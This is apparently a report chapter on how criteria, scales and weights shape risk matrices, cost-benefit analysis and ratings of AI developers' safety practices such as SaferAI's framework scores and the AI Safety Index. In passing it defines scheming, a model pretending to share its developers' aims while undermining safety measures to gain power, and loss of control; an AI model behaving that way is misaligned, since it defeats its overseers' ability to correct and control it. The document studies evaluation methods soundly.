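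The department's test for whether something deserves its own criterion is to hold everything else equal. In its example, a drug company has two compounds that would cost the same to develop and earn the same return, but one would meet a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, medical need matters to it for some reason beyond profit and deserves its own criterion. The release committee could imagine two plans that are identical, including in user benefit, except that customer demand is higher for one. If the committee doesn't care which it gets, it should drop customer demand as a criterion. If it prefers the more popular plan, it should name the reason, which may well be revenue.

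This test works better than looking for causal links. Security affects misuse, but a developer may also want it to protect trade secrets or customers' data. Removing security from the list would leave those purposes out.

### Multiplying ratings in a risk matrix

Many organisations rate the likelihood and the impact of a risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. These ratings are usually ordinal: they show the order of the levels but not how far apart they are. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2 but not necessarily twice as high, yet multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were.

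Multiplying likelihood and impact ratings can rank risks in the wrong order. A rare catastrophe rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact scores 5, while a more ordinary failure rated 2 and 3 scores 6, so the failure appears to deserve attention first. But if each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase, such as from one case in 10,000 to one in 1,000 or from a loss of £1 million to one of £10 million, the catastrophe is a tenth as likely as the failure and a hundred times as costly. Its expected loss is therefore ten times as large. On scales like these, people should add the ratings, because adding the exponents of powers of ten multiplies the quantities they represent. The sums are 6 for the catastrophe and 5 for the failure, which is the right order. CORTEX and Murphy and Matthews's framework, two of the AI risk scores described earlier, both multiply a likelihood rating by an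 impact rating.

A risk matrix is a table that turns these two ratings into a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of such tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequency tends to fall as severity rises, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

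The simplest matrix shows how that can happen. In it, a likelihood above 50 percent is high, a loss above £50 million is high, and a risk is "medium" if exactly one of the two is high.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 60% | £10 million | £6 million | Medium |
| In between | 40% | £40 million | £16 million | Low |
| Rare and large | 10% | £60 million | £6 million | Medium |

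The risk with by far the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating. A manager who used this matrix to decide which of the three risks to tackle first would never pick the right one, whereas choosing at random would be right one time in three. The "low" box would also include a 1 percent chance of losing £1 million, an expected loss of only £10,000.

More categories would reduce these errors but not remove them. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which works through Cox's proof, explains that ranking errors can occur even when probability and impact are unrelated. The errors are worst when the two are negatively related, which seems likely in AI risk, where chatbots constantly make small mistakes and catastrophes are rare.

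Cox compares a matrix with exact figures for frequency and severity, which teams that use a matrix often lack. Their realistic alternative may be an argument with no structure. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's warning using data on infections from tainted blood, accept that a matrix can be useful for promoting discussion and separating high risks from low ones, a more modest use than setting priorities or budgets. Many engineers go further. A search of papers published since 2000, described in the petroleum industry magazine JPT, found 68 that recommended risk matrices as best practice and demonstrated their use. A team that can estimate even rough ranges for likelihood and loss should multiply those instead of the ratings.

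### The dispute with cost-benefit analysis

Some economists think that better scales and gates can't fix multicriteria analysis. Dobes and Bennett, in *Multicriteria Analysis and the Emperor's new clothes*, call it arbitrary and fundamentally flawed, no better than adding apples and oranges. Analysts have no theory for choosing the criteria, the length of the scoring scale or the weights. If they ask stakeholders, those with a personal interest in the result will pick the criteria that suit them, and people with less influence may have no say. Dobes and Bennett describe a focus group in Canberra in 2009 that set weights for the environmental effects of building materials. It became clear afterwards that none of the participants had understood categories such as "terrestrial eco-toxicity". The list of criteria also left out the cost of the materials.

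They add that multicriteria analysis puts a price on things, even though many of its users prefer it because they object to such pricing. In their hypothetical example, an analyst gives equal weights to the area of bushland a project saves and to the project's cost. They argue that these weights imply that saving 1,500 hectares is worth $14,000, or about $9 a hectare. They say no reputable economist would dare to calculate a value so crudely.

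This inference holds only if the analyst also gave the 1,500 hectares and the $14,000 scores of the same size, because equal weights alone don't set a price. If the hectares had scored +4 and the cost −2, equal weights would value the land at $28,000, assuming scores rise in proportion to cost. Dobes and Bennett's example therefore has the problem Steele and colleagues describe, that a weight means nothing until someone says what a point on each scale stands for.

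Still, any weighted sum that includes money implies a price for everything else in it. The toaster family gave a weight of 30 to the £12 difference between the cheapest and most expensive models and 25 to an adjustable slot, so the slot was worth £10 to them. By the same calculation, a warming rack was worth £6. The family can check these weights by asking whether they would really pay £10 more for the slot. If an analyst finds that the weights value bushland at $9 a hectare and nobody believes it, the weights are wrong. The implied price is an objection to unchecked weights, and publishing it would let outsiders check them.

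Decision analysts answer the complaint about apples and oranges by converting results into strengths of preference before adding them. According to the Department for Communities and Local Government, "apples can be compared with oranges" if people first build a scale for how strongly they prefer one result to another, then weight the scales against each other. This answers the complaint about units as long as equal steps on a scale stand for equal steps in preference and the weights take account of each scale's range. It doesn't justify scoring impacts from −4 to +4 by feel and weighting them by how important they sound. The UK options-appraisal guidance also rejects such "simple scoring and weighting", so critics and defenders agree about the crudest version.

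The reply also leaves open whose preferences should count. Dobes and Bennett say that the priorities of officials and stakeholders will match society's only by chance. The department's manual treats the choice of whose preferences to use as ultimately political.

Dobes and Bennett prefer cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on each effect and adds up the results. Economists base these values on what the people who gain would pay and what the people who lose would accept as compensation. They can sometimes infer these amounts from behaviour, for example by comparing the prices of similar houses in quiet and noisy streets, and otherwise they ask people in surveys.

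The manual concedes that the method has one clear advantage, which is that a positive total suggests a project is worth doing at all. A weighted sum shows only which of the listed options is best, so the committee's table would have a winner even if every release plan would do more harm than good.

Cost-benefit analysis also contains value weights. Suppose a new AI service is worth £50 each to 1,000 well-paid users, and 1,000 low-paid workers whom it harms would each accept £30 as compensation. The net gain is £50,000 − £30,000 = £20,000, although in practice the workers usually don't receive the compensation. If a pound matters twice as much to the workers as to the users, the result is a net loss of £10,000. Counting every pound equally is therefore a choice about whose interests matter, as is choosing the weights in a scorecard. According to the manual, UK analysts rarely adjust for income,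 partly because they disagree about how to do it.

Dobes and Bennett also argue that different analysts would get broadly the same answer from a cost-benefit analysis. Much of this agreement comes from using the same standard values. UK transport analysts, for instance, generally value travellers' time and safety at rates that don't depend on each traveller's income, a choice the manual describes as a political judgement. A government that published standard weights would make scorecards more reproducible in the same way. Standard values usefully stop analysts from choosing new ones to suit each project, but agreement between analysts doesn't prove that the values are right.

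Decision makers can also rely too much on one number when the total is in pounds. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios, which divide a project's benefits by its costs, among the problems it set out to correct. It says the Treasury doesn't endorse arbitrary thresholds for these ratios and that a ratio below one isn't automatically poor value for money. This is sensible if important effects have no price, but officials must then again use judgement to decide how much those effects count.

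Unpriced effects are the strongest argument for multicriteria analysis. The department's manual says that it is hardly ever realistic to value every cost and benefit in money, and gives social cohesion as an example of an effect that is hard to value this way. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions* (Danielson, 2009) explores the method's potential for public decisions that involve conflicting values and effects without a market price. AI releases have some effects that can be priced and others that can't, such as people losing trust in what they read. In the earlier blackout example, access to a new model raised the expected number of long blackouts from 0.05 to 0.15 a year. If a blackout costs £2 billion, the extra risk costs £200 million a year, which a developer or regulator can compare directly with the model's value to its users. If that estimate were wrong by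 up to a factor of 27 in either direction, the true cost could be anywhere from about £7 million to £5.4 billion. Pricing the risk makes the comparison clear but doesn't make the probability more certain.

Cost analysis and weighted scoring can be combined. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to put everything that has a money value into a separate cost analysis, score and weight only the rest, and then ask whether the extra benefit of one option is worth its extra cost. Suppose staged access would earn a developer £30 million less than full access but score two points higher on the criteria that have no money value. If the developer chooses staged access for that reason, it values each point at £15 million or more, a figure that its shareholders and the public can dispute.

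## How the layout of a rubric changes the weights people give

Weights come from people's answers to questions, and the layout of the questions affects the answers. Suppose a developer's safety rubric has six items on cybersecurity, such as whether a model can write working attack code, and two on loss of control, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. Assessors score two models, with 10 as the safest. Model A gets 8 on every cybersecurity item and 5 on both loss-of-control items, and Model B's scores are the reverse.

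If the two topics counted equally, the models would tie at 6.5. If every item counted equally, cybersecurity would have 75 percent of the weight and Model A would win by 7.25 to 5.75, although nobody has argued for giving cybersecurity that much weight. The committee could set its own weights, but experiments suggest that listing six cybersecurity items would still influence the weights it chose.

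### Topics with more items get more weight

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the criteria in value trees, diagrams that divide broad objectives into more specific criteria. Each tree had three objectives and between three and six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker with those that derived the weights from holistic judgments. Weber and colleagues think spelling out an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to call to mind.

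Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer a more specific explanation. They suggest that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them, then adjust it towards what they really think, but not far enough. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. A simple version of the idea is:

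stated weight = a × considered weight + (1 − a) × starting weight

Here a is the fraction of the distance people move from their starting weights to the weights they would choose on reflection. Suppose the committee would, on reflection, give cybersecurity 30 percent of the weight and loss of control 70 percent, but moves only halfway there (a = 0.5). It can weight all eight items at once, or it can weight the two topics first and then divide each topic's share among its items.

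| Method | Starting weight on cybersecurity | Stated weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all items equally | 75% | 75% | **7.25** | 5.75 |
| Weight eight items at once | 75% | 52.5% | **6.6** | 6.4 |
| Weight two topics first | 50% | 40% | 6.2 | **6.8** |
| Use the considered weights | n/a | 30% | 5.9 | **7.1** |

Weighting the topics first gives the right winner here, but it still overweights cybersecurity. Asking the committee to assign weights both ways makes it possible to correct this. The two starting points are 25 points apart and the stated weights are 12.5 points apart, so the committee must have moved halfway from each starting point to its considered weight. Moving halfway took it from 50 to 40 percent, so its considered weight for cybersecurity is 30 percent.

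Jacobi and Hobbs fitted a fuller model to the weights that employees of an electric utility gave to the environmental and economic effects of plans to expand the power system. Each employee gave one set of weights using a hierarchy and another without one. The results were consistent with anchoring on equal weights, and the model estimated what the weights would have been without anchoring. But a correction like this assumes that people adjust in the same way each time, and nobody can observe the unanchored weights to check.

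Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that earlier researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. If ten assessors raise their average weight on cybersecurity by 10 points after a split, each may have added 10 points, or two may have added 50 and the others nothing. Averages also tend towards even weights. If one assessor puts 80 percent on cybersecurity and another puts 80 percent on loss of control, the average can be 50 percent on each, though neither assessor chose even weights. Nearly even averages therefore don't prove that anyone started from equal weights.

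*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports a follow-up experiment in which individuals' weights did change with the structure of the tree. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen) traces this partly to the numbers people choose, which mainly reflect the order of importance and not how much more one attribute matters than another. Dividing these numbers by their total, so that the weights add up to 1, accounts for the rest of the change.

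For example, an assessor might give loss of control 100 points and cybersecurity 80, which puts 44 percent of the weight on cybersecurity. If the rubric then splits cybersecurity into six items, their points should still add up to 80, or about 13 each. But an assessor who thinks each item is fairly important may give each one 40 points. Cybersecurity then has 240 of the 340 points, or 71 percent.

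Rules that turn a ranking into weights have the same problem. Suppose three criteria get 3, 2 and 1 points according to their rank, so the first has half the weight and the second has a third. If someone splits the second criterion into two that rank second and third, the four criteria get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Together, the two new criteria now have half the weight, and the most important criterion has fallen to 40 percent.

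A higher weight after a topic is split into more items isn't always a mistake, because the extra items may remind people of something they had overlooked. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe research in which people asked to list their objectives typically named about half as many as they later recognised as relevant when shown a list. A committee that gives loss of control more weight after reading six detailed items about it may have learned something. It can check by describing loss of control and the topic it is compared with in similar detail, then seeing whether the difference in weight remains.

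Pöyhönen also found that people who learned more about the weighting method could become less biased. Most of the subjects in this research were students with no stake in the result, and in 1998 Pöyhönen knew of no reports on whether the biases occur in real decisions. Jacobi and Hobbs later studied utility employees, who were closer to real decision makers because they weighted effects that matter in their own industry.

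### People adjust too little when the range changes

A weight should shrink when the options differ less on its criterion, as the release committee's weight on security did when the scale changed. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people make this adjustment but don't go far enough. Their range sensitivity index compares the change people make with the change they should make. It first turns each weight w into odds, w / (1 − w), then calculates:

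index = (new odds − old odds) / (ideal odds − old odds)

An index of 1.0 is ideal, and 0 means people didn't change the weight at all. Suppose security and user benefit each have a weight of 0.5, so the odds are 1. If the range on security shrinks to a fifth of its original size, the ideal odds are 0.2, which corresponds to a security weight of 0.17. Someone with an index of 0.34 would lower the odds only to 0.73 and the weight to 0.42.

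*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists an average index of 0.34 for both von Nitzsch and Weber's study and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler, with values between 0.07 and 0.75 across the two. In 1991 Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to the range in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. People may therefore respond to ranges mainly when they have no other idea of what a good score is. This could be true of results on a new AI benchmark, but "security" is a familiar idea that people already consider important.

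The question used to elicit weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Direct importance ratings, in which people say how much each criterion matters, had a range sensitivity index of 0.12. Swing weights had an index of 0.62. Trade-off weights, which are based on how much people would give up on one criterion to gain on another, had indexes of 0.63 to 0.78. Fischer's explanation is that people take account of ranges when a method makes them compare actual differences on one criterion with those on another. However, people also gave the most important criterion more weight under the trade-off method than under the other two, so a method with a higher index can still be biased.

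Morton and Fasolo describe a similar problem when people put a value on something directly. People say they would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wild birds, perhaps because their feeling about dead birds doesn't grow with the number. Assessors who rate the importance of "preventing misuse" may likewise respond to the thought of misuse, and give it similar weight whether the plans differ by one incident a year or by a thousand.

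### Swing weighting and its record

Swing weighting tries to solve this by asking about the differences between the available options. For the three release plans, it would go like this:

1. The committee imagines a plan with the worst score that any of the three gets on each criterion: 4 on misuse safety, 7 on reliability, 6 on security and 1 on user benefit.
2. It chooses the criterion it would most like to raise to the best available score. It picks user benefit, which can go from 1 to 9, and gives this swing 100 points.
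3. It chooses the next swing in the same way, then the one after that. Misuse safety (4 to 9) comes second and security (6 to 8) third. Reliability can't improve, so it gets 0.
4. It compares each swing with the first. A committee that kept to the trade-offs in its original table would give misuse safety about 63 points and security about 17.
5. It divides by the total of 180, which gives the same weights as the earlier correction for the local scale: 0.56 for user benefit, 0.35 for misuse safety and 0.09 for security.

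These weights are right for plans that hardly differ on security, but a developer that published a weight of 9 percent on security would look careless. Monat suspects that this conflict is one reason people resist lowering their weights. If every bridge design far exceeds the safety standard, small differences in safety may deserve little weight, but nobody wants to say that safety is unimportant.

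Monat also shows that an index of 0.62 may be too low. In his example, a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 compares three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. That weight should fall to 0.18 because the prices are almost the same. With an index of 0.62, it falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94. It costs $200 less than the runner-up but has worse mileage, performance and style.

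He then tested swing weighting on people, including 42 graduate students and staff who compared three cars. The swing weights put the best car first for 98 percent of them, but for six people ranked the worst car above the second-best, which cost $100 more and had slightly better mileage and style. In a similar test with televisions, everyone's weights put the best set first, but 23 percent of people's weights ranked a Hitachi above a Sony that cost $9 more, needed fewer repairs and had better sound. Although prices ranged over only $19, the median weight on price was 0.32 among participants whose swing weights gave a different ranking from Monat's own method, compared with 0.10 among the others.

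In Monat's own method, people build a global scale from terrible and excellent prices they know from experience, then rate importance directly. It gave the expected ranking for everyone in both tests, and in a third test, with guitars, the two methods did about equally well. But he designed the tests to be hard on swing weighting, with prices that mattered a lot to people and hardly differed. They show how swing weighting can fail, but not how often. His expected ranking for the cars is also open to dispute, since a buyer could reasonably prefer saving $100 to getting one more mile per gallon and a little more style.

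Some evidence also counts against Monat's approach. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on ranges people had in mind intuitively were no better than weights based on stated ranges. Monat replies that they never asked people to name the ends of their scales. In any case, direct importance ratings would need to be tested like the toaster family's weights, by checking whether people would accept the trades the ratings imply.

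### The first number matters

Swing weighting starts at 100 points and works down, while SMART (the simple multi-attribute rating technique), another common method, gives the least important criterion 10 points and works up. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, had 146 university students in Tehran use both methods to weight cost, travel time, pollution and comfort for a trip across the city. They compared the weights of the 108 students who named the same most and least important criteria with both methods.

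| Criterion, by importance | SMART (starts at 10) | Swing (starts at 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.420 | 0.362 |
| Second | 0.306 | 0.283 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| Least important | 0.068 | 0.128 |

The least important criterion got almost twice as much weight under swing weighting as under SMART. This fits the idea that people who start at 100 stay near it, which makes the weights too even (equalizing bias). But people judge importance in SMART and improvements from worst to best in swing weighting, so the starting number may not explain the whole difference.

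Keeping the points too close to 100 could change the release committee's decision. Suppose the committee uses the recommended method and ranks the three swings in the right order, but gives them 100, 80 and 70 points instead of 100, 63 and 17. On the local scale, delay would now beat staged access by 6.0 to 5.8.

Rezaei and colleagues recommend the best-worst method, which Rezaei developed. People compare the most important criterion with all the others, then compare all the others with the least important one. Among 84 students, the average weight on the top criterion was 0.555 with this method, 0.425 with SMART and 0.367 with swing weighting. The researchers take the wider spread of weights as a sign of less bias, but nobody knew the students' true weights, and a method that exaggerated differences would also have spread the weights out.

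The numbers people consider first also affect their scores. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) asked 320 people from six European countries to judge apartments by rent and commuting distance. Participants named a rent such that a drop from €1,500 to that rent was worth as much to them as a further drop to €700. Before answering, one group considered low rents (€860, then €1,020) and another considered high ones (€1,340, then €1,180). The low group's answers were on average 42 percent of the way up the range and the high group's 49 percent, or about €1,036 and €1,092 on the full range of €700 to €1,500. For commuting distance, the averages were 40 and 45 percent.

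The researchers had fixed the weights at 0.5 each, so only the scores could change the total. An apartment of middling rent and distance got an average value of 0.52 from the low group's answers and 0.59 from the high group's. A gap that size could easily reorder options as close together as full access and staged access.

They tested two remedies. Suggesting no starting number produced an average value of 0.54. Suggesting both a low number and a high one produced 0.54 or 0.56, depending on the order. Both remedies gave significantly lower values than the high numbers alone, but neither made the scores accurate. Participants had chosen the apartment to be exactly as good as two others worth 0.5, so the right answer was 0.5, and the group with low starting numbers came closest on average.

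Even without a suggested number, a method needs something to compare the criteria with. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people made trade-offs between rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. The middle criterion had an average weight of 0.27 when they traded each criterion against the one they considered most important, 0.33 when they traded each against the least important, and 0.30 when both sets of answers were used. A method that combines two sets of answers will usually land between them, so this doesn't show that 0.30 is right. A committee can still use 0.27 to 0.33 as a realistic range of weights to try in a sensitivity analysis.

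People can also use the option they already have as a starting point. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people chose between a job with a short commute and little company and one with a longer commute and more company. When people imagined leaving an isolated job with a very short commute, 70 percent chose the job with the shorter commute. When they imagined leaving a sociable job with a long commute, 33 percent did. The jobs on offer were the same each time, but people cared more about a loss than about a gain of similar size. A committee that scores a new model by its differences from the last release may therefore weigh a loss of safety more heavily than one that scores both models from scratch.

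## Weighted ratings of AI developers' safety practices

Organisations that rate AI developers on safety have to make these choices about criteria, scales and weights. The French nonprofit SaferAI has made its choices unusually easy to examine. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They published all 780 scores with a reason for each, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can recompute the ranking.

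### How SaferAI scores a framework

The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each with a quarter of the total weight:

- **Risk identification:** how the company looks for known and unknown risks, and how it thinks each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements trigger stronger safeguards.
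- **Risk treatment:** what safeguards it promises, and how it checks that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what outsiders learn about it.

Each dimension gets a fixed quarter of the total weight, regardless of how many criteria it has. Governance has 19 criteria and identification has 12, so counting every criterion equally would have given governance 29 percent of the weight and identification 18 percent. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be.

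Scorers choose from seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it never mentions the subject, 10 for a bare mention, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 for an exemplary one. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish more finely between no mention and a bare mention than between middling efforts. The weighted average then treats these labels as quantities, so if two criteria have the same weight, raising one from 25 to 50 adds two and a half times as much as raising the other from 0 to 10 with a bare mention.

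Under some criteria, one practice can substitute for another. For example, a company with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks if it commits to robust external ones. Vague commitments score lower than firm ones.

One researcher drafted the scores for three dimensions, and a second drafted those for governance. Two others reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent with each other, but as with the grant panels that agreed only after discussion, it doesn't show whether another team would have reached the same ones.

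| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
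| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. It is 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can adopt risk committees and audits from banking or aviation. The ceiling is lowest in analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for defining and measuring acceptable AI risk may not exist yet.

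The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because the highest of twelve scores tends to include an error in the company's favor. If all twelve companies deserved the same score on a criterion and the scorers' errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 16 points too high on average. Companies further from the frontier may also face less pressure to carry out what they promise, which would make promises easier to make. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta has the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

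### Which comparisons survive other weights

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on the equal weights. Anthropic scores 23 points lower on identification than on governance, so moving one percentage point of weight from governance to identification lowers its overall score by 0.23 points. The same change lowers OpenAI's score by only 0.03 points, so moving five percentage points eliminates the lead.

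| Identification / analysis / treatment / governance | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 25 / 25 / 30 | **35.4** | 33.4 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 (published) | **34.3** | 33.3 |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| 35 / 25 / 25 / 15 | 32.0 | **33.0** |

The published dimension scores are whole percentages, so the weight that produces an exact tie may be slightly higher or lower. Few people could justify giving governance a weight of 25 percent rather than 20.

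The lead also depends on the scale. Governance scores range from 7 to 49 percent across the twelve companies, while analysis scores range only from 5 to 28, so governance has more influence on the ranking despite the equal weights. If each dimension were rescaled so that its lowest scorer got 0 and its highest 100, OpenAI would lead 90 to 86. SaferAI's fixed scale is the better choice because a company's scores don't change when others join or leave the list, but the reversal is another reason to treat the two companies as tied.

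Most other comparisons depend less on the weights. The twelve companies form 66 pairs, and in 33 of them one company scores at least as high as the other on all four dimensions, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. If every dimension gets between 15 and 35 percent of the weight, 56 of the 66 pairs keep their order. Anthropic and OpenAI always take the first two places, and Magic, Naver and Cohere always take the last three. The order in the middle is much more sensitive to the weights. For example, Meta falls behind Google DeepMind if about six percentage points of weight move from analysis to treatment.

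This test doesn't change the weights inside each dimension, and some of them are large. *Risk Identification* (2025) is a score sheet based on SaferAI's criteria from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also rates AI companies. It gives half of the weight for known risks to how well a framework covers them. Known risks make up 40 percent of the risk identification dimension, which makes up 25 percent of the total, so this one criterion counts for 5 percent of the total (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5). Raising a company's score on it from 50 to 75 adds 1.25 points to the total, more than Anthropic's lead.

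The scores can move that much without any change in the document. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was still in force in June 2026. In SaferAI's July 2025 sheets, it scored 27 percent for identification, 34 percent for analysis (*Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025)) and 38 percent for governance (*Risk Governance* (2025)). In the later study, it scored 32, 28 and 35 percent, and its score for how OpenAI makes go/no-go decisions rose from 50 to 75. A shift of six points in one dimension moves the total by 1.5. The July edition also used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed. Most likely, the scorers read the same text differently the second time, perhaps because they now had more companies to compare it with.

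### Two ratings with a wider scope

Stelling and colleagues score only what companies promise in their frameworks. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers what they do. In July 2025 it had seven weighted categories:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
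| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** |

Scheming here means a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. Scheming and extreme security together make up a third of the weight, but they add at most 2.3 points to any company's total because every company scores poorly on them. They lower all the scores but barely affect the ranking.

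Stein-Perlman weights criteria partly by how important they are for safety and partly by how much signal they provide. Readers therefore can't tell from a low weight whether the rater thought a criterion was unimportant or provided little signal. For example, a company's defences against spies may matter enormously even though outsiders can learn little about them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read the evidence on the companies and gave them letter grades in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0), averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages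 the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

The domain average is calculated mechanically, but each grade in it is a holistic judgment. Averaging several experts' grades should remove some of the noise. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts disagreed. The institute also acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

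Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so its first place doesn't depend much on how the domains are weighted, but its grade does. All companies do worst on existential safety, meaning their preparations for systems that match or exceed human abilities, and best or nearly best on information sharing. If existential safety had half the weight and the other domains shared the rest, Anthropic would get about 2.2, a C.

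Choosing the indicators also involves value judgments. One indicator under information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer can be completely open about its risks and still oppose that policy.

Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28, a C, in the 2026 edition, though one passage of the 2026 edition still gives it a C+. Changes in rank can also mislead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had "improved to fourth from sixth". Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just above it, both fell below 0.9. The 2026 edition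 also had two new indicators of current harm and one new expert, so not every change in a score reflects a change at the company.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

| Rating | What it assesses | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | All public documents | Weak | Very weak |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Actions and public information | 21% | 5% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
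| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Six domains | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| AI Safety Index, frameworks domain | Frameworks | C | C- |

Different weights can't explain this, because Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of the index's domains. No weighting of those scores would put Meta ahead.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. Meta's framework described concrete ways in which a model could lead to a catastrophe and gave more detail on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind's research and model documentation, which help it in other ratings, didn't count. This explanation fits SaferAI's first ratings, reported by TIME, in which SaferAI considered all public documents and put Google DeepMind a category above Meta. But the companies'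 policies also changed in the meantime, so scope may not be the whole reason.

The result in the index's frameworks domain is harder to explain by a difference in scope, because the domain takes its indicators from SaferAI. The institute gave its experts SaferAI's evidence, but the experts did their own grading and put Google DeepMind ahead. Both companies had revised their frameworks by the 2026 edition, but those revisions did not create that order. In December 2025, before the revisions, the gap between the experts' grades was even wider, a C+ against a D+.

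The remaining difference probably comes from how the raters combined the evidence. An expert who has just read about Google DeepMind's safety research may rate its framework more highly as a result, which scoring each item independently is meant to prevent. SaferAI's checklist, by contrast, rewards a framework for describing a process in detail, even if the process is poor. The difference of one percentage point between the two companies in SaferAI's table is too small to need much explanation.

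### What critics can check

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. The criteria also measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that nothing would trigger it. Reasonable scorers may also disagree about whether a passage should score 25 or 50.

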